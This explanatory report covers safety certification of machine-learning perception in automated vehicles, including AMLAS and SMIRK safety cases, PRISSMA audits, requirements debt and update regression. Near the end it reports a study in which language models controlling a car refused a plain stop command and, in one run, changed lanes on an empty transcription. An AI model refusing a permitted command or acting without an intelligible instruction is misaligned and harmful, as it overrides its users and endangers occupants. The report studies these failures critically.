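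## How are the results documented for certification?

A test result counts towards certification only if the manufacturer links it to a claim about the vehicle. Suppose a lane detector finds 2,252 of 2,400 markings in a test, and the manufacturer wants to claim that lane centring is acceptably safe on dry highways in sunshine. The manufacturer has to argue that the 2,400 markings resemble those the car will encounter, and that a detector with this recall keeps the car in its lane. If either argument is wrong, the claim can be false even though the test result is correct.

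A safety case contains a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree, splitting the top claim into narrower ones until a single document can support each. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way to draw such trees, has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications, so a reader can see what the team took for granted. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN structures an argument but offers little help in judging its content. Some teams also draw the tree only after they have made their decisions.

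### Approving a vehicle and certifying a model

Type approval covers the vehicle as a whole, not the perception model separately. Approving a model alone would mean little, because the same detector can be safe in one car and unsafe in another. The model's safety case is therefore part of the vehicle's.

A supplier that advertises a "certified" model may only have had its development process assessed. DL-SPICE is one such process assessment for deep learning. An assessor might check whether the supplier reviews its requirements and tracks its data versions. A good rating makes careful records more likely, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians the model misses.

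AMLAS, the University of York's method, also links the model's safety case to the vehicle. The safety case's top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements the vehicle team assigned to it, in a defined environment. It assumes those requirements are right, so a safety case for the lane detector would not show if 0.66 metres were the wrong limit for the lane-centring car.

### The six stages of AMLAS

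*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance into six stages, each ending with a written argument.

| Stage | What the team does | What it produces, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which vehicle requirements the model must help to meet | Requirements assigned to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable performance and robustness requirements | Model requirements, results of checking them |
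| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, collection log, results of the checks |
| 4. Learning | Chooses, trains and tests a model | The model, development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests every requirement independently, or proves that the model meets it | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the vehicle and plans for its errors | Vehicle test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

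These are 23 of the 34 items. The other 11 are six blank argument templates and five descriptions that the team supplies, such as those of the vehicle and its environment.

In the data stage, the team has to look for gaps in the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, there are 16,856 combinations. A check might find that the data includes no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team may leave such a gap, but must record it and explain why it doesn't matter.

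The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers are not allowed to see these data, because they could then correct the model's errors on individual images without fixing the underlying weakness. The team repeats the deployment stage whenever it updates the model in the vehicle.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake for pedestrians, is a complete public example of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the ODD to a rural road on a clear day with the sun overhead, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

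The team wrote 20 requirements for the data. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and no labelled box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A simulator then produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, 185 GB in all. The team trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for internal tests, and kept the other three, a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, for verification. Engineers from a different company in the project led the verification.

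SMIRK's safeguard is an autoencoder that rejects unfamiliar objects. At first it examined the whole image, but a cone made too little difference to stand out from the background. The team therefore had it examine only the area around each detection. It still couldn't reliably tell shapes from people at close range, so it is active only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, the system ignores it from then on.

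These are the verification results for the four requirements on hits and misses. The limits are those in the written requirements:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
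| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. But the last of the four requires success in 99% of sequences, whereas their results table allows failures in up to 3%. Neither version of the detector meets all four requirements as written, because the version with the safeguard fails the last one and the detector alone fails the one on false detections.

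### Whom the safeguard rejected

Within 50 metres, the safeguard removed 157 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. The results by slice show that it rejected the businesswoman in 13 images, the boy in 203 and the construction worker in 2,546. None of the three appears in the training data, but the worker's clothes probably differ most from the clothes in that data.

The safety case doesn't give how often SMIRK missed the worker within 50 metres. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 30,900 of the 92,592 images. On that estimate, SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of those images, above the 7% limit. The team checked the requirements separately only for children, which it considered the most difficult slice, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. Its log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly visible people and the safeguard's problems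 at close range, but not the worker.

SMIRK braked in all 25 whole-system tests with pedestrians, but the worker appeared in only four of them. At 95% confidence, those four tests rule out only failure rates above about 53% for the worker.

A test also counted as passed as soon as the car began to brake. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16.00. (The 25 tests were meant to cover every pair of conditions, but in about half of them the recorded speed of the car lies outside the planned range. In test 6 the plan says 15 to 20 m/s and the result says 3.73.)

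Borg and colleagues admit many limits and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what the team put there, so the detector has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the children are boys. The safety case doesn't cover security. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what because the industrial partners were so worried about liability. The case gives no confidence bounds for its results, and the number of images would be a poor basis for them because the 208,884 verification images show only three people.

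The team deserves credit for letting outsiders find these problems. A commercial safety case might contain the same mistakes, but only the manufacturer and its assessor could notice them.

### What PRISSMA asks a manufacturer for

The French PRISSMA project looked at certification from the authority's perspective. *Evidence to be Provided on the Development Process*, by Marliere, Habib and colleagues, describes an audit by a technical service, a body that examines vehicles under the authority's supervision. The audit takes two people three to four days, and the report follows within 21 days. If the score is below 80, the manufacturer has to start again.

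The manufacturer fills in an information document adapted from the EU act of 2022. It covers the ODD, sensors, acceptance criteria, safety concept, test methods, results and their uncertainty, stored data, cybersecurity, software updates, the operating manual and periodic inspections. PRISSMA added a heading for embedded AI, under which the manufacturer states what type of AI it uses, for example supervised learning, and whether the AI handles perception, planning or actuation. The manufacturer also describes its quality management and technical documentation for each AI system.

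SMIRK's safety case would leave much of this document empty because it has no track or road tests, operating manual, cybersecurity approval or plan for inspecting cars in use. On the other hand, PRISSMA's AI heading has no entry for the training data, its separation from the test data, or results by slice. A manufacturer could put these in the technical documentation, but an auditor working through the list might not notice if they were missing.

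The project's sample reports also show how a summary can leave out failures. Testers first drove a Volkswagen Golf with predictive cruise control through two scenarios with crossing pedestrians and one with a cyclist ahead. The car failed the pedestrian scenarios, so the testers judged them irrelevant to this car and took measurements only in the cyclist scenario, which it passed all ten times. That may be reasonable for a cruise control, but someone who read only about the ten passes wouldn't know the car had failed the other scenarios.

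The testers then varied details such as speeds and angles in two series of ten runs each. One run in one series and two in the other ended with an impact or the driver stepping in. The summary still lists both series as successful. With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 51%.

### A record for one lane-detection requirement

An evidence record lists the evidence for a single claim. The requirement in the following example comes from the York lane-centring study, and the rest is invented.

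| Entry | Content | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Recall above 0.910 for the markings of the car's own lane | Whether the later entries use the same limit |
| Source | Hazard of leaving the lane, through the York derivation | The arithmetic, and the unmeasured assumption that errors become 5% more likely with each frame |
| POD | US highway, dry, sunshine | Whether the PODs together cover the vehicle's ODD |
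| Model | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file | The fingerprint of the model installed in the car |
| Data | Training set T7, and test set V4 from two states that T7 leaves out | The recording locations in both sets |
| Sensor | One camera, 1.4 m above the road, 100 images a second, software 5.1 | The camera in the car |
| Test method | One image and one marking from each of 2,400 road sections, with a tolerance of 20 cm | The whole test, by running it again |
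| Failures found | 148 misses, 30 of them on concrete in low sun, mostly white paint with little contrast | The images of the misses |
| Known gaps | Sections from the same drive may not be independent, and single images don't show how long an error lasts | The first gap, by recalculating with whole drives |
| Decision | Release for high sun only | Whether the car really switches the function off in low sun |

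The results by slice lead to the decision:

| Slice | Markings found | Recall | Lower bound | Recall above 0.910? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, high sun | 1,146 of 1,200 | 95.5% | 94.0% | Yes |
| Concrete, high sun | 564 of 600 | 94.0% | 91.4% | Yes |
| Asphalt, low sun | 372 of 400 | 93.0% | 89.6% | Undecided |
| Concrete, low sun | 170 of 200 | 85.0% | 78.5% | No |

To limit the chance that a slice passes by luck, the team divides the usual 5% risk equally among the four slices and calculates each bound at 98.75% confidence using Wilson's formula. The overall recall of 93.8% would have passed easily and hidden the problem with concrete. In the concrete slice, even the upper bound of 89.8% is below the limit.

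For asphalt in low sun, the team has too few examples. If the true recall is 93%, it needs about 1,830 markings to have an 80% chance of showing that recall is above 91.0%. For concrete, the developers can retrain the model, but that would create version 3.3, and the team would have to repeat the tests on all four slices. Until then, the car can calculate the sun's height from the time and its position, and refuse to start lane centring when the sun is low.

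An assessor can check the fingerprint, the camera and the calculations without relying on the manufacturer's word. Checking the labels takes more work. If the assessor relabels 300 randomly chosen markings and finds no mistake, the share of wrong labels is probably below 1%.

The assessor has to take other parts of the record on trust. The assessor can't tell from the files whether the developers looked at V4 while choosing the model, whether somebody removed awkward road sections before the test, or whether versions 3.0 and 3.1 failed on the same data. Testing the model on a dataset the manufacturer has never seen would avoid most of these doubts. That is expensive, and the dataset is fully secret only for the first test, because the manufacturer learns something from every result.

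### When the maker argues its own case

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already believe the product is safe, and so look for evidence that supports that belief. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

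Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the team to record counter-arguments, called defeaters, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater might have been that the safeguard rejects people in unfamiliar clothes. To refute it, the team would have had to count rejections for each figure, and would have found that the safeguard was rejecting the construction worker.

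A team that believes in its product may still record only the defeaters it can refute. Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's unsolved problems. They propose a template for requirements, testing and the period after release, with questions in each phase about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes it harder to forget a topic, but a team can still fill in every box with weak objections. Defeaters would probably be more useful if somebody outside the team wrote them.

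Independent assessment helps in the same way, within limits. SMIRK's testers were independent of its developers and tested it on data the developers hadn't used, yet the safety case still reported their results with the wrong limit for image sequences. An assessor who compared each result with the original requirement would have found the error within minutes. But PRISSMA's two auditors have less than a week to assess a whole vehicle, so they can examine only a sample of the evidence this closely.

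Indicators from cars in use can show that a safety case was wrong. AMLAS requires the vehicle to keep checking the assumptions behind the model's case during operation. Road images have no labels, so the manufacturer can't measure recall directly, but it can count how often the lane detector finds nothing where the map shows a marking. Suppose the release tests suggest that this should happen in about 5% of images in dry sunshine, and the fleet reports 15%. The manufacturer then has to find out whether the detector is worse than documented or the map is out of date. For this to work, the safety case must state before release what figure would trigger an investigation, because a manufacturer that chooses the figure afterwards can set it just above whatever the fleet reports.

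## What makes the process difficult in practice?

An evidence record is only useful while its requirement, model and tests still match. Interviews with engineers, most of them working in Sweden, suggest that keeping them matched is one of the hardest parts of the job.

### What engineers reported in 2023

Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers from Gothenburg and their partners held seven group interviews with 19 people from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and an image-labelling company. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023) analyses the answers about requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah et al., 2023) analyses those about data, labels and suppliers. Because both papers use the same interviews, they don't confirm each other independently.

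About 90% of the participants discussed how to break a requirement for the whole vehicle down into requirements for the vehicle's parts, and several found this difficult. One could work out roughly how accurate the system had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another said that customers usually ask for something abstract, such as never missing a pedestrian. Some customers send precise requirements, but their own data make these impossible to meet. The participants kept their target figures confidential, so the interviews don't show how companies choose a number like 90% recall.

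Many teams start with rough requirements and refine them through testing. One safety engineer described repeatedly restricting the operational design domain (ODD) until the remaining triggering conditions were acceptable.

Participants in a study by Heyn and colleagues worried more about inconsistent labels than imprecise ones. When a vehicle ahead is changing lanes, for example, labellers may disagree about which lane it is in. A model trained on both answers can't learn a consistent rule, whereas a box two pixels too wide does little harm. The study recommends working on consistency first, but the vote behind this was close. At a workshop with 25 people, consistency received five of the 31 votes on labelling problems, one more than each of the three runners-up.

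### Requirements that fall behind the model

*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) uses "requirements debt" to mean the work that builds up when a team changes a system without updating its requirements and tests. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025.

The specification may no longer match the model. If a team extends a pedestrian detector to predict where people will walk, but the specification still covers only detection, nobody has to test the predictions.

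Tests may lag behind releases. If a full retest takes six weeks and a new version comes out every four, the team releases 13 versions a year and can fully test fewer than nine.

When a sensor changes, the other requirements may not be updated to match. Suppose the test set leaves out pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall. With the old camera, a person 1.7 metres tall reaches that limit at 85 metres, so the test covers a requirement to detect people within 80 metres. A new camera with a wider view has a focal length of 1,000 pixels instead of 1,500, so the same person reaches the limit at 57 metres. If nobody changes the 30-pixel rule, the detector can pass without being tested on people of that height between 57 and 80 metres.

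The interviews show that practitioners see requirements changing, but they are weaker evidence that these changes cause debt. For instance, Saeeda and Abraham quote a chief executive on calibration who says only that vehicles are getting new kinds of sensors, not that anyone skipped a recalibration. The sample is small and mainly Swedish. They report 13 companies, but their table lists only 11, with Volvo and Zenseact appearing twice. Saeeda and Abraham recommend a register of overdue retests and a safety case that the team updates with each retraining, but they did not test either.

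### The supplier has the model, the carmaker has the hazards

In *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer analysis of the 2021–22 interviews, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues describe how carmakers and suppliers divide the safety work. The supplier first develops its component for an assumed vehicle. The carmaker then analyses the hazards of the real vehicle, derives safety requirements and makes them a condition of the contract.

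A supplier might test its pedestrian detector only up to 50 metres because it assumes that the car can always stop within that distance. If the carmaker installs the detector in a car that drives at 80 km/h, the car needs 68 metres to stop on a wet road, given a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s². The supplier's tests and the carmaker's hazard analysis can both be correct, and someone will notice the mismatch only by comparing the two distances.

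That comparison is difficult because the carmaker and the supplier each have only part of the evidence. One interviewee said that a carmaker normally sees a supplier's development details only at joint reviews on site, because those details are the supplier's intellectual property. The supplier may not know which missed pedestrians would lead to a collision. The carmaker applies for type approval, so it has to answer the assessor's questions about training data that it may never have seen.

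One remedy is to write the assumptions into the interface between the two companies. *CUBICS* defines a contract for each perception component that states the assumed conditions of use and a probabilistic guarantee for each situation. In the example, the supplier would have to state both the 50 metres and the recall it guarantees on a rainy night. The carmaker could also run the supplied model on its own test set, which the supplier never sees. This doesn't require access to the training data.

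Several interviewees preferred a closer partnership. One said his company had chosen suppliers it could have a dialogue with, rather than the cheapest or most accurate ones. Heyn and colleagues recommend such partnerships, along with shared open-source tools and a traceable record of how the partners selected the data. They did not compare projects that work this way with projects that don't, so it is unclear whether partnerships lead to safer models.

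### A better average and a worse slice

Retraining adjusts parameters that the model uses in all conditions, so learning from new daytime images can change what it does at night. Here are invented results for a detector before and after an update, on the same test set:

| | Day | Rainy night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Old model finds | 16,920 (94%) | 1,840 (92%) | 18,760 (93.8%) |
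| New model finds | 17,460 (97%) | 1,740 (87%) | 19,200 (96.0%) |
| Found before, missed now | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| Missed before, found now | 900 | 60 | 960 |

The average improves by 2.2 percentage points, but on rainy nights the new model falls below a 90% limit that the old one met.

A pedestrian whom the old model detected but the new one misses is a negative flip. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides the number of negative flips by the size of the test set, which gives 520 / 20,000, or 2.6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 2.8%. Neither overall figure shows that the rate on rainy nights is 8% or more.

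A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a regression, meaning a loss of performance after an update, is acceptable if a gain elsewhere, possibly a more important one, makes up for it. If the requirement sets a minimum recall for every condition, this reasoning works only while recall stays above that minimum. Better detection by day can't justify 87% recall on rainy nights if the minimum is higher.

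Developers can try to repair a model without retraining all of it. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with a Fujitsu classifier for car images, intended for security applications. The team's program changed only parameters that affected the wrong answers but had little influence on the correct ones. They tried 66 settings, ten times each. For front and rear views of cars, they found settings that fixed some errors without breaking any correct answers in that class. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking some correct answers. When they tried to prevent every regression on both the training and test data, the program typically fixed one error or none.

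### Which tests to repeat

In conventional software, engineers can trace which tests a changed line of code could affect and repeat only those. As *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out, this established method relies on changes to the source code. Retraining can change every parameter without changing any code, so the team can't assume that any slice is unaffected. Tests on recorded data are cheap enough to repeat in full, whereas vehicle tests usually are not. A workable rule might be:

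1. Run the old and new models on every slice of a test set that the developers never use for training.
2. Reject the update if any slice fails its minimum recall, whatever the average.
3. Reject it if a critical slice, such as people in the car's path, loses significantly more detections than it gains.
4. Otherwise, repeat the vehicle tests that came closest to failing last time, plus a random sample of the others.

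The update in the example fails at step 2.

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a stricter rule for software that sorts documents. The rule blocks any new version that scores lower than the current one on any critical class or on a fixed test set. For a vehicle with many slices, the same rule could block almost every update. A new model that is exactly as good as the old one will score lower by chance in about half of the slices, so with ten slices it would pass only about once in 1,000 attempts. Tolerating small losses lets them accumulate, and half a percentage point per monthly update adds up to six points a year. The fixed minimum in step 2 limits this decline.

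Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, including co-authors from General Motors, tested a method similar to step 4 in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026). They simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios. Their 224 tests took 59 hours. The method ranks tests by how close the car came to breaking a requirement before the update, for example by straying almost a metre from the lane centre. Across five updates, it saved up to 3.3 hours on average while finding 78.8% of the tests that revealed a failure. Saving about three hours does not seem to justify missing a fifth of these tests. The updates also affected the driving controllers, not a retrained perception model. The method works best when tests that were close to failing before an update are still the critical ones afterwards, and retraining a perception model may change which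 tests are critical.

The safety case needs updating too. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software that first reruns the parts of the argument that a change affects directly, then reruns the parts that depend on them only if those results change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if it satisfies the component's interface contract. Relying on local checks is safe only if the contract covers everything the vehicle relies on. For example, a new lane detector could match the old one's recall, and so satisfy a contract based on recall, but miss markings for longer at a time, which would undermine the safety argument for lane centring.

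### Driving without an object list

If an end-to-end model plans a path directly from camera images without listing pedestrians, testers can't calculate its recall or check whether it meets a requirement to find 90% of pedestrians. Some end-to-end models also output detected objects, but a good detection score doesn't guarantee that the planned path accounts for those objects. Saeeda and Abraham warn more generally that requirements written for an older architecture can contradict a newer one.

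The team can instead set the requirement on the car's behaviour. For example, the planned path might have to stay at least a metre from every pedestrian in 99.9% of the test scenes for each condition. Testers can also run each scene with and without the pedestrian to check that the path changes because of her. However, a failed test no longer shows whether the model failed to detect her or detected her and planned a bad path, so the developers know less about what to fix.

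*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) proposes a test that also works without an object list. The tester specifies how the behaviour should change with the input, for instance that the car should slow down when visibility drops. A program then searches for scenes in which the old and new versions of the driving system differ most in how badly they violate this rule. The rule is only relative, so a car that slows from 80 to 70 km/h in dense fog could satisfy it and still be driving far too fast.

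Developers can also have a language model explain the car's decisions, as Wayve has done with its LINGO-2 model. This gives testers statements to check against the scene, but a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the manoeuvre. A separate pedestrian detector that checks the planned path would be more useful for certification, because the team could apply the original recall requirement to it.

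### Language models and the standards

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines how well current standards cover language models that control a vehicle. Safety engineers normally follow a model from data collection to testing, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model can't choose or inspect its training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals only briefly with value alignment, which here means that the system behaves in line with human values and with what people intend it to do. It suggests, among other things, specifying the values for the model, which in practice can mean giving it written instructions. Feakins and colleagues consider this approach untested in safety-critical use. They also find nothing in the standards that answers whether a model keeps a consistent view of the situation from one moment to the next. ISO 21448 does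 already cover delay, which is a familiar problem.

In one test, four language models each received 30 commands through Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a spoken command and uses a language model to choose the car's action. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 31 m/s travels 57 metres. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

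GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". In another run, the transcription of a command to slow down and move right was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane. A requirement that the car not start a manoeuvre without an intelligible command would let a team test for this failure.

The models chose the same action as a simple keyword program for 57% to 70% of the commands, but this doesn't measure whether they were right. The keyword program responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, and all four models chose the same action. Feakins and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that such failures can happen, not as a measure of how often they do. The experiment also covers only spoken commands, so it doesn't show how a language model would respond to a pedestrian in a camera image.

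One proposed safety argument is meant for carmakers that still want to use a language model. The carmaker has to justify its choice of model, test it in the vehicle's own context, add safeguards and show that it always responds in time. Parts of the argument are marked as incomplete, including the safety monitor, because it is still unclear how one would work.
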